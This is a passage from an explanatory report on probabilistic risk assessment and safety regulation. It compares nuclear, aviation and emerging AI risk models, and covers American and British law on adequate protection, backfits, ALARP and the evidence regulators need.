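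Five reactors melted down in those three accidents, three of them at Fukushima. Five independent meltdowns would be very strong evidence against the estimate, but a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design, quite unlike the reactors at the two American plants in the study. Small amounts of fuel melted in a few early reactors, and it is debatable whether to count those cases.

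Counting only American plants makes the comparison fairer but leaves less data. Those plants have had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years. The 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year, which easily includes the study's figure and many others.

*WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study with the experience of commercial reactors and, in one version, US Navy reactors. It concluded that the study could not have underestimated the probability of a meltdown. That conclusion now looks overconfident, because engineers did not discover how much of the Three Mile Island core had melted until they got cameras and tools inside the vessel later in the 1980s.

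### When the calculation itself is wrong

A PRA gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that the PRA is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that for very rare disasters this assumption can matter more than anything in the calculation. Their formula is

P(accident) = P(accident if sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose that analysts report a probability of one in a million a year. A cautious reader thinks there is a 1% chance that their model is badly wrong, and that in that case the true probability is 1 in 1,000. Then

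0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11 in a million.

Ten of those eleven parts come from the possibility of a mistake.

Assuming a 1% chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of the statistical results checked in two leading journals were wrong. The theory or the model can also be wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

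A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues answer that a reported probability close to zero can fall only slightly, while it can rise a great deal. They also argue that their reasoning wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it.

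The more serious difficulty is estimating the probability of an accident if the calculation is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard. If the cautious reader chooses 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Someone who wants a frightening or reassuring answer can usually choose an estimate that produces it. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust a tiny probability than for calculating a better one.

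It also matters much less for ordinary reactor estimates. With the same 1% and 1 in 1,000, a meltdown rate of 1 in 20,000 rises only to about 1 in 17,000. The argument is strongest against estimates far too low to check against experience. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), for example, applies it to estimates for particle colliders.

Ord and colleagues recommend checking an estimate with separate arguments that do not depend on the same assumptions, much as a plant might use a different type of pump as a backup so that the same flaw is less likely to disable both.

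### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft makers have to meet a far lower probability limit than reactor owners do. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that there be less than one failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The limit applies to each type of failure separately, not to crashes from all causes combined.

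An aircraft manufacturer can't show by flying that a failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, it would need three billion hours without the failure. Engineers instead list the ways in which each system could fail, decide which would be catastrophic, and use fault trees and measured failure rates to calculate how often those would happen. They must also show that no single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and they look for causes that could make several parts fail together.

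The search for shared causes matters because missing one can make the estimated probability of an accident far too low. The designers of the DC-10 airliner thought it practically impossible to lose all three of its hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 burst over Iowa. The fragments disabled all three systems, and the crash killed 112 people.

Software doesn't fit this arithmetic well. A pump wears out and fails more or less at random, so engineers can measure how often it fails. A software fault is systematic, meaning it appears whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that software engineers use more rigorous development methods where a failure would be more dangerous, rather than relying on measured random failures. The regulator then has no failure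 rate to check and relies on the quality of the development process.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed how much a safety assessment depends on the severity assigned to a failure before its probability is calculated. Flight-control software pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Boeing had not classed this failure as catastrophic, so the strictest requirements did not apply. It had made that choice largely because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

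### PRA in the NRC's Part 53

In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) describes it as the agency's first new licensing framework for reactors since 1989. Applicants may use Part 53 instead of the older rules, and it gives them more freedom in design and operation if their risk analysis supports their choices.

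The approach behind Part 53 uses a PRA of the particular design to draw up the list of accidents, instead of relying on the agency's standard list. The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* set out such a system in 2007. The system allowed frequent events to have only very small consequences and rarer events to have larger ones, and it kept defence in depth as protection against errors in the PRA.

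Southern Company's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (2019) set frequency ranges for classifying accidents, and the NRC accepted the method in 2020 as one way to prepare an application. An accident sequence belongs to the design basis if its frequency is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year. Below that, down to 1 in 2 million a year, it is beyond the design basis but still needs analysis. These ranges apply to whole sequences, whereas the NRC's other 2026 proposal, for the older rules, sorts accidents by their first event.

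Errors in a PRA matter more when regulators use bands, because an error can put an accident in the wrong one. In the invented plant, a broken pipe followed by the loss of both pumps happens about once in a million years, which puts it beyond the design basis. An analyst who forgot that a shared cause can disable both pumps would calculate a frequency of once in 10 million years, which would put the sequence below the lowest band.

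New designs also have the least experience to draw on. Engineers have decades of records on water pumps, but far fewer on pumps for molten salt. But Part 53 may not require a full PRA from every applicant. Nuclear News reports that the NRC expanded the wording on alternative approaches to risk in the final rule.

### Risk models for advanced AI

Since 2025, several groups have tried to apply these methods to AI. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, have made one of the most detailed proposals and applied it mainly to cyberattacks. They choose a scenario, such as a criminal gang attacking a company, and estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

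Experts estimate these quantities first for attackers without AI, and then for attackers who have an AI model that can solve test problems of a given difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts per gang to 15 and the success rate to 2%, the expected damage rises to $60 million. In the full method, experts give ranges instead of single numbers, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to show how uncertain the total is.

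*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* takes a broader and rougher approach. It guides assessors through an AI system's abilities, its knowledge and the ways it can act on the world, to look for routes to serious harm. Because there is so little history, assessors then give each route a probability band, which may span a factor of ten, instead of a precise figure.

Both methods lack several inputs that a reactor analyst would expect. One is component failure rates, because an AI model has no separate parts to test. Developers can test the whole model, but a test question may resemble real use much less closely than a pump's test start resembles a real start. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous test requests, its failure rate in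 use may not be 1%, because the mix of real requests is very different from the mix in the test and some users will keep trying until a request works.

Nobody has a complete list of failure paths either. Standard risk models can include an allowance for paths the analyst has missed, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and say they do not claim to have found every path. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats the lack of a complete list as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI. It suggests that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while another, working like insurance underwriters, estimates how likely and costly they are. This might well produce a longer list, but it can't show that the list is complete.

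Shared causes are a problem here too. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so success at one step of an attack makes success at the next more likely. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this by asking experts to assume the earlier steps have worked. They still treat alternative routes as independent, and they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related, and that most current AI risk models assume none are.

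Experts have to fill these gaps with judgment, as they did for reactors, but nuclear experts could at least draw on decades of experience with pipes and pumps. Murray and colleagues report that a single cyber model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills, so they have also tried using AI models in place of experts. The answers were fairly consistent, but Jackson and colleagues worry that this approach is circular, because AI systems are estimating the risks of the same kind of system.

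Experience offers little help so far. Two years of use without a catastrophe rules out only rates above 1.5 a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Near misses could add a lot of evidence, as they did for reactors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes an early attempt to build fault trees from reports of AI incidents, but Jackson and colleagues found that near misses are not well documented. AI also has no standard risk model, like the NRC's for reactors, for calculating a probability from a near miss.

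If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and the damage hardly changes, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against the model. Such a check would provide much less evidence about a loss of control over AI, for which there is no comparable record of past damage.

AI risk models may still be useful for ranking dangers, which was also the most durable part of the Reactor Safety Study. Two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. To decide whether a system is safe enough, a regulator needs an upper limit on the risk. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may give only a lower limit, because they leave out scenarios nobody has modelled. A low estimate would therefore not show that the system was safe, though a high one could be a reason to act if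 the experts' numbers are accurate.

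## How much safety the law requires

Even with a perfect estimate of an accident's frequency, someone would still have to decide how safe a plant must be, and whether to consider the cost of making it safer. Under American nuclear law, regulators must ignore cost when they set a minimum level of safety, but may weigh it when they decide whether to require more. British law takes cost into account over a much wider range of risks, but can require an operator to spend several times as much on a precaution as it is expected to save.

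### Adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the regulator to ensure that reactors provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase. Nourbakhsh, an adviser to the committee of experts that reviews reactor safety for the NRC, notes in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that Congress left the regulator to decide what it means in practice and that the courts have consistently accepted this.

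In practice, the NRC's own regulations mostly determine how much safety the law requires. According to *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980), a note in a Columbia University law journal, the NRC and the courts presume that a plant that complies with the regulations is safe enough. A local objector can overcome this presumption only by showing that something about that particular plant makes the regulations a poor guide to its safety.

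Adequate protection allows some risk. In the leading case, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit borrowed the Supreme Court's comparison with driving a car, which carries some risk although few people would call it unsafe. But an owner cannot avoid providing adequate protection by saying it cannot afford to. If the NRC decides that a plant needs a second emergency pump for adequate protection, the owner must buy the pump or shut the plant.

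The need for a plant's electricity does not change the level of safety the law requires either. In a 1973 case about the Maine Yankee plant, the Atomic Energy Commission reasoned that whether people need a reactor has no bearing on how safe it is, and the D.C. Circuit quoted this reasoning with approval.

The standard may be less strict than this makes it sound. Officials who decide what is adequate usually know roughly what the next improvement would cost, and no formula prevents them from setting the minimum just short of that improvement. The Columbia note, written before the 1987 ruling, described the regulations as reflecting the agency's view of acceptable cost.

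### The 1986 safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the NRC set numerical goals for reactor safety in a 1986 policy statement. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

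About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first limit comes to 5 in 10 million a year. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000, which makes the second limit 2 in a million.

Nobody can measure risks that small, so NRC staff use two accident frequencies as substitutes. Damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years at each reactor, and a large release of radioactive material before the neighbours can leave should happen less than once in 100,000 years. Suppose that such a release gives a person living within a mile a 3% chance of dying promptly. Then

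1/100,000 × 3/100 = 3 in 10 million a year,

which is below the limit of 5 in 10 million. For cancer, suppose that a melted core in an open containment building gives the average person within 10 miles a 0.4% chance of a fatal cancer. Then

1/10,000 × 4/1,000 = 4 in 10 million a year,

which is a fifth of the limit.

The calculation shows that the frequencies are compatible with the goals, but the figure for core damage is older. According to the NRC's account of the policy, the industry's trade association suggested 1 in 10,000 in 1981, so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen at most about once every few decades across all American plants. In 1982 the Commission proposed the same figure for large core melts.

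That 1982 draft also called for the risk to society to be "as low as reasonably achievable". The Commission dropped the phrase in 1983 and said that nobody should do further cost-benefit analysis of a plant that met all the numerical objectives. The goals therefore became a standard for when the agency should stop asking for improvements.

The NRC's safety goals cover the risk of death but not the loss of land and homes. Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed nobody promptly, but roughly 150,000 people had to leave the area. A plant could meet both goals and still have a fairly high chance of causing a disaster like that. The NRC also left sabotage out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk.

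The policy is not a regulation, so a plant that misses the goals does not break the law. According to another NRC paper, the policy has mainly affected the guidelines that staff use to decide whether an improvement is worth ordering.

### The backfit rule

A backfit is a new requirement for a plant that already has its licence or approval. Under a 1970 rule, the regulator could order a backfit that gave "substantial, additional protection". The presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC look systematically at older plants. The head of an NRC reform task force complained that staff demands under the rule had cost consumers billions of dollars and might have made some plants less safe.

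In 1985 the NRC added a cost test for backfits. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged it in court, arguing that the agency could never consider cost when ordering a backfit. The NRC replied that it would ignore cost when enforcing the minimum level of safety, but could consider it when deciding whether to raise that minimum.

The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions and held that the Act has two tiers. In the first, the NRC must set and enforce adequate protection without regard to cost. The Act's safety provision does not mention cost, and the judges noted that Congress had explicitly required cost-benefit analysis in a flood-control law as early as 1936. In the second tier, the NRC may order extra precautions. Because these precautions are optional, it may consider whether they are worth the money. The court struck down the whole 1985 rule because it did not clearly separate the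 two tiers. Judge Stephen Williams agreed with the result but did not join the long discussion of adequate protection because he thought the two sides did not disagree about it.

The NRC issued a new rule in 1988, section 50.109 of its regulations. Under the rule, the NRC can order a backfit only if it would substantially increase overall protection and that increase justifies the costs. The agency must document its analysis. The test does not apply when a plant needs the change to comply with an existing rule or its licence, when the change is necessary for adequate protection, or when the NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate.

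The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again. It wanted the rule to contain "objective criteria" for telling a necessary improvement from an optional one, because otherwise officials could avoid an expensive measure by calling it optional. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule without requiring such criteria in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), though it left room for challenges to particular decisions. The owner with the disputed pump can therefore argue about the pump's cost only if the NRC puts it in the second tier, and the agency has a good deal of freedom in choosing the tier.

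Suppose that the NRC is considering a $20 million filter that would prevent a release of radioactive material costing $20 billion. The plant will run for another 30 years. If the release has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected benefit is

1/100,000 × 30 × $20 billion = $6 million.

The filter costs more than three times that, so it fails the test. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the benefit is $60 million and the filter passes easily. The benefit equals the cost at a probability of about 1 in 30,000. Estimates for rare accidents are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so two competent analysts could easily disagree about whether the filter passes.

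Agencies usually discount future benefits, treating a dollar saved in 20 years as worth less than a dollar today. At 7% a year, the two benefits fall to about $2.5 million and $25 million. Neither result changes, but at 1 in 10,000 the filter now passes only narrowly.

An analyst also has to put a dollar value on avoiding radiation exposure. In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial value of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided (one person-rem is a dose of 1 rem to one person, or 0.1 rem to each of ten people). The agency raised the figure to $2,000 in the 1990s and to $5,200 in 2022. A backfit that failed in 2013 because its health benefits were slightly too small might pass at the current figure, even if nothing at the plant had changed.

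### The American rules after Fukushima

In March 2012 the NRC issued three orders in response to Fukushima. One required every plant to have portable pumps, generators and other equipment that could keep the fuel cool if all the usual alternating-current power failed indefinitely. Another required 31 reactors with relatively small containment buildings, of the same general type as those at Fukushima, to have reliable vents that could release steam before the pressure became dangerous. The Commission justified both as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh their cost.

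The third order covered instruments for measuring the water level in the pools that hold used fuel. Uncertainty about those levels had distracted the emergency workers at Fukushima. The commissioners exempted the order from the backfit rule, without finding the instruments necessary for adequate protection or applying the cost test.

The Commission changed its view of how much safety was adequate because of Fukushima, although American plants had not become more dangerous since the agency's task force judged them safe enough to keep running in 2011. The 1988 rule lets the Commission make such a change without a cost-benefit analysis. The industry had proposed much of the portable equipment, so nobody challenged the decision in court.

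A more expensive proposal was to add filters to the vents. After a core melts, the steam leaving through a vent carries radioactive material, and a filter can catch most of it. In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended filters at a cost of roughly $16 million a reactor. They had calculated that the expected benefit was less than the cost, because the accidents were so unlikely. They based the recommendation instead on arguments they could not put into dollars, mainly defence in depth and the uncertainty in the estimates.

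In March 2013 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to order filters on reactor vents. It required the vents to keep working after a core had melted, and asked its staff to study filtering further. The staff found that the risk to individuals living nearby was already far below the 1986 safety goals, and the Commission dropped the idea in 2015. Sweden had required filtered vents in the 1980s, partly to prevent long-term contamination of land, which the American goals do not cover.

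Shortly before, part of a 2011 rule on emergency planning had passed the backfit test on qualitative rather than numerical grounds, according to an NRC table of past decisions. Like filters, emergency plans do not prevent a core from melting, but they reduce the public's exposure if it does. The commissioners therefore had more choice under the cost test than the arithmetic suggests.

In 2014 the Commission also rejected a proposal to empty the fuel pools faster. Used fuel needs several years under water. Owners can then move it to dry casks of steel and concrete, but many American owners leave it in crowded pools for much longer. If a crowded pool lost its water, the fuel could catch fire and contaminate a very large area. The staff studied a severe earthquake at one plant and estimated that it would cause a release from the pool about once in 10 million years or less often. At that frequency,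 preventing a loss of even $1 trillion is worth only $3 million over 30 years.

That reasoning is sound if the frequency is right. But Ord and colleagues argued that when an estimated probability is very low, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than its result, and once in 10 million years is that sort of estimate. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences criticised the staff's work in 2016, partly because it did not deal with sabotage and largely ignored harm more than 50 miles from the plant.

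The recalculated earthquake and flood hazards led to a similar dispute. The staff wanted a permanent rule that would make owners protect their emergency equipment against earthquakes and floods as severe as the new estimates. In 2019 the commissioners removed that requirement by three votes to two, and left the agency to decide plant by plant whether the new estimates justified a backfit.

Nourbakhsh has suggested a way to narrow this discretion. The regulator could require the dose at the site boundary to stay within the existing reference limit of 25 rem for every accident estimated to release radioactive material more than once in a million years. Owners of plants that exceeded the limit might then have to fit a filter even if it failed the cost test. The regulator would still depend on the estimated frequency but would no longer need to put a price on the damage.

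### The British test of reasonable practicability

British law requires operators to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The usual authority is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Part of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The Board argued that it could not afford to support every roadway in its mines. The court found for the widow because the Board had to justify leaving this particular roadway unsupported and had offered no evidence comparing the risk there with the cost of supporting it.

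Lord Justice Asquith said the owner should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The owner may leave out the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner should make this comparison before an accident, when nobody knows whether one will happen.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies the same idea to almost every employer. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A British operator therefore has to show why it has not already fitted a piece of safety equipment, whereas an American owner can wait for the NRC to show that the benefits of a second-tier backfit justify its cost.

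British law does not set a ratio for gross disproportion. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the 1974 Act in most industries, refers to figures from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s. On those figures, an operator should be ready to spend up to about 3 times the expected benefit to protect workers. For the public, the multiple rises from about 2 when the risk is low to 10 when it is high.

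At a release frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the $20 million filter had an expected benefit of $6 million, so it fails the American test. A British operator who applied a multiple of 2 to that benefit would have to spend up to $12 million, and could also leave the filter out. At a multiple of 10, the limit would rise to $60 million and the operator would have to install it.

British regulators also set limits on what is tolerable. A risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is normally unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below about 1 in a million a year, regulators do not usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty still applies. The ALARP comparison matters most between these limits. The upper limit is roughly equivalent to adequate protection, except that it is a published number. It also allows much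 more risk than the NRC's safety goals, which are closer to the lower British limit.

Limits on individual risk do not account for how many people a single accident could kill. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, therefore has a separate target for accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more. The total frequency of such accidents at a site should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

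The operator makes its argument in a safety case. For the filter, it might claim that the present containment building keeps the risk ALARP, and support the claim with tests of the building, a PRA and a comparison of the filter's cost with the harm it would prevent. The regulator examines the argument and can withhold permission if it is weak. Britain extended the approach to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after the *Piper Alpha* platform exploded and 167 people died. Any law requiring safety cases from AI developers would also need something like the tolerability limits, since a developer cannot show that a system is safe enough until someone has set the level of risk that is acceptable.

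A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The contractor had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

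### The present challenge

In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump explained why he wanted new accident thresholds. He wrote that the NRC had "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. He noted that the agency had authorised few reactors since 1978, and that only two of those had entered commercial operation. He also noted that other energy sources harm people, for example through air pollution. He ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with safety.

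The president cannot change the Atomic Energy Act by executive order, and this one requires the NRC to act within the law. The agency therefore still may not weigh those benefits when it sets the level of adequate protection. But it can change its judgement of what is adequate and remove requirements that it never had to impose. The NRC estimates that the package of licensing changes that includes the new thresholds would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

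Another 2026 proposal deals with routine radiation rather than accidents. Current rules limit the dose to 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. They also require owners to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. The NRC would keep the limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which owners must take more precautions, such as monitoring and training, as expected doses approach the limits.

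In his order, Trump attacked ALARA for resting on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. But the NRC has kept the model. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency considered setting a dose below which exposure would count as safe and concluded that the scientific evidence does not support one.

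The NRC objects to ALARA mainly because it is vague. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports the agency's view that inspectors applied the duty inconsistently and that companies spent money on it with little benefit to safety. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to a law that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and also tells people to drive as slowly as they reasonably can. He expects a clear limit to help especially the designers of small new reactors. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), he denied that the agency was lowering its safety standards.

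Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that the NRC accepts that small doses of radiation cause harm but proposes to allow more of them to save the industry money. He told Texas Public Radio that ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", is imperfect but has kept exposures very low. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, supports the change because people disagree about what is "reasonable".

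The limits alone would allow much higher doses than most workers get now. The NRC estimates that each rem causes 4 fatal cancers per 10,000 people. At that rate, receiving 5 rem every year for 30 years would raise a worker's chance of dying of cancer by about 6 percentage points. Workers with measurable doses at American reactors have typically received about 0.1 rem a year, which adds about 0.12 points over 30 years. Nobody expects all their doses to rise to the limit, and Nieh does not expect major changes at existing plants. But ALARA is the rule that requires an owner to justify a dose of 2 or 3 rem that a cheap shield would have prevented.

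The proposal would also let companies ask permission for a worker to receive 10 rem in one year, as long as the worker's total stayed within 25 rem over five years. The NRC expects this to be rare and mainly for jobs such as refuelling and upgrades. Caffrey said she would accept such a dose occasionally but not every year.

Regulators could solve the problem that a vague duty creates for designers without dropping the duty. The NRC has put a price on avoided radiation in some decisions since the 1970s, and the current value is $5,200 per person-rem. Under a rule based on that value, an owner would have to install a shield that saves 10 person-rem if it cost up to $52,000, but not if it cost more. Such a rule would be nearly as clear as a speed limit and would still require the cheap improvements.

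The NRC took comments on the proposal until 31 August 2026. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the NRC expected to finish the rule in the coming months and that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. According to Texas Public Radio, the change could take effect early in 2027.

Britain has had a similar debate over how much safety spending is proportionate. A government-commissioned review under the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become too cautious and complicated, and that companies and regulators often spent far more on reducing small risks than the benefit justified. Much of its criticism concerned how people apply ALARP. A company that fears a long dispute with its regulator may agree to an expensive precaution that the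 law does not require, and the regulator has little reason to object. The review called for clearer guidance on when a risk is tolerable and when further spending is disproportionate.

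## What evidence a regulator must have

A regulator that knows how safe a plant must be still needs evidence that a particular danger is serious enough to act on. Owners who dislike a new requirement usually call the danger speculative, and judges have to decide whether it is. Few judges can settle the science themselves, so they mostly examine the regulator's evidence and reasoning.

American courts developed their main tests for a regulator's evidence in the 1970s and 1980s, largely in pollution cases. The feared harm was usually cancer or slow poisoning, which might take decades to appear.

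### Acting before anyone is hurt

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed the waste into Lake Superior, eventually 67,000 tons a day. The federal government and three states sued, and in 1973 they argued that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos. The fibres were in the air people breathed in Silver Bay and in the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. Asbestos workers who inhaled a lot of dust had high rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether much smaller amounts in the air were dangerous, or whether swallowing the fibres did any harm.

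The trial judge heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days and ordered the plant to close at once. The company appealed, and in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) the Eighth Circuit found the evidence weak. Silver Bay's air had more fibres than St Paul's, but nobody could measure the level reliably. Researchers had found virtually no fibres from the plant in tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk lake water for at least 15 years. But asbestos workers had somewhat more stomach and bowel cancer than expected, perhaps because they coughed up fibres and swallowed them. Arnold Brown, the main expert appointed by the court, could not predict that anyone would get cancer, but as a doctor he thought that a known human carcinogen should not be in the air or the drinking water.

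The judges accepted that the discharge had not yet harmed anyone and could not say that it probably would. They still ordered the company to stop. Federal law covered water pollution "endangering" health, and they read that word to include potential harm. An "acceptable but unproved medical theory" linked the fibres to cancer.

The weak evidence did affect the remedy. Closing the plant would certainly have put more than 3,000 people out of work, while the harm from its pollution was uncertain. The Eighth Circuit therefore gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste disposal to land, as part of changes the company expected to cost $243 million. It ordered faster action on air emissions, where the evidence was stronger. Reserve stopped dumping waste in the lake in 1980.

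A dispute over lead in petrol raised the same question about a regulator's rule. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages over five years. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health". Lead is poisonous in large amounts, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But most people got more lead from food than from air, and children with severe lead poisoning had usually eaten flakes of old paint. The EPA could not identify anyone who had been poisoned by lead from cars alone.

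Three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the case first and struck down the rule by two votes to one. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the majority wanted the EPA to show that cars add a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount causes a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The majority also thought that only past harm could convincingly prove potential harm. If that were the law, regulators could do very little about an accident that had never happened.

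*Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) is still a leading American authority on regulating before harm occurs. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the EPA's rule on lead in gasoline by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it then misses. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm may justify a rule just as a large chance of a smaller harm may. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, objected that people know from experience what plagues and storms do. Wright replied in a footnote that a new kind of threat never has a record of past disasters, and that Congress had wanted the EPA to act before the first one.

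Wright let the EPA rely on trends, imperfect data and connections that it suspected but had not fully proved, though not on "hunches or wild guesses". The agency had studies in which volunteers who breathed leaded air absorbed more lead, and others in which people near busy roads had more lead in their blood. It also suspected that small children swallowed lead in street dust, but admitted that this was still a hypothesis.

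Judge Malcolm Wilkey, in dissent, thought this evidence was too weak even if the majority had read the law correctly. In a study of seven cities, lead in the air explained only 3% of the difference in blood lead between city and suburban residents. He also pointed out that the children who eat dirt are mostly toddlers, who do not play on the busy roads where lead dust was heaviest. According to a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter, the close vote and deep disagreement were signs of how much trouble judges still had reviewing decisions about the future.

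The EPA seems to have been right about the lead in gasoline. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less of it, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. In 1977 Congress endorsed the majority's approach by letting the EPA regulate air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

### Significant risk

The Supreme Court set a firmer limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had cut the permitted level in air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about the danger at 10 parts per million, and its policy did not require any. Under that policy, OSHA assumed that no amount of a carcinogen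 is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, said that OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a "significant risk". He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal. He left the agency to set the threshold between those two levels.

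Stevens and two other justices said that OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, though not that any particular worker would probably die. Stevens did not require the agency to calculate an exact probability or to support its finding with "anything approaching scientific certainty", and he allowed it to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

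Only four justices supported the significant-risk requirement. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule because he thought Congress had unlawfully left the basic policy choice to the agency. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the requirement made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. Later courts have still treated the requirement as binding on OSHA.

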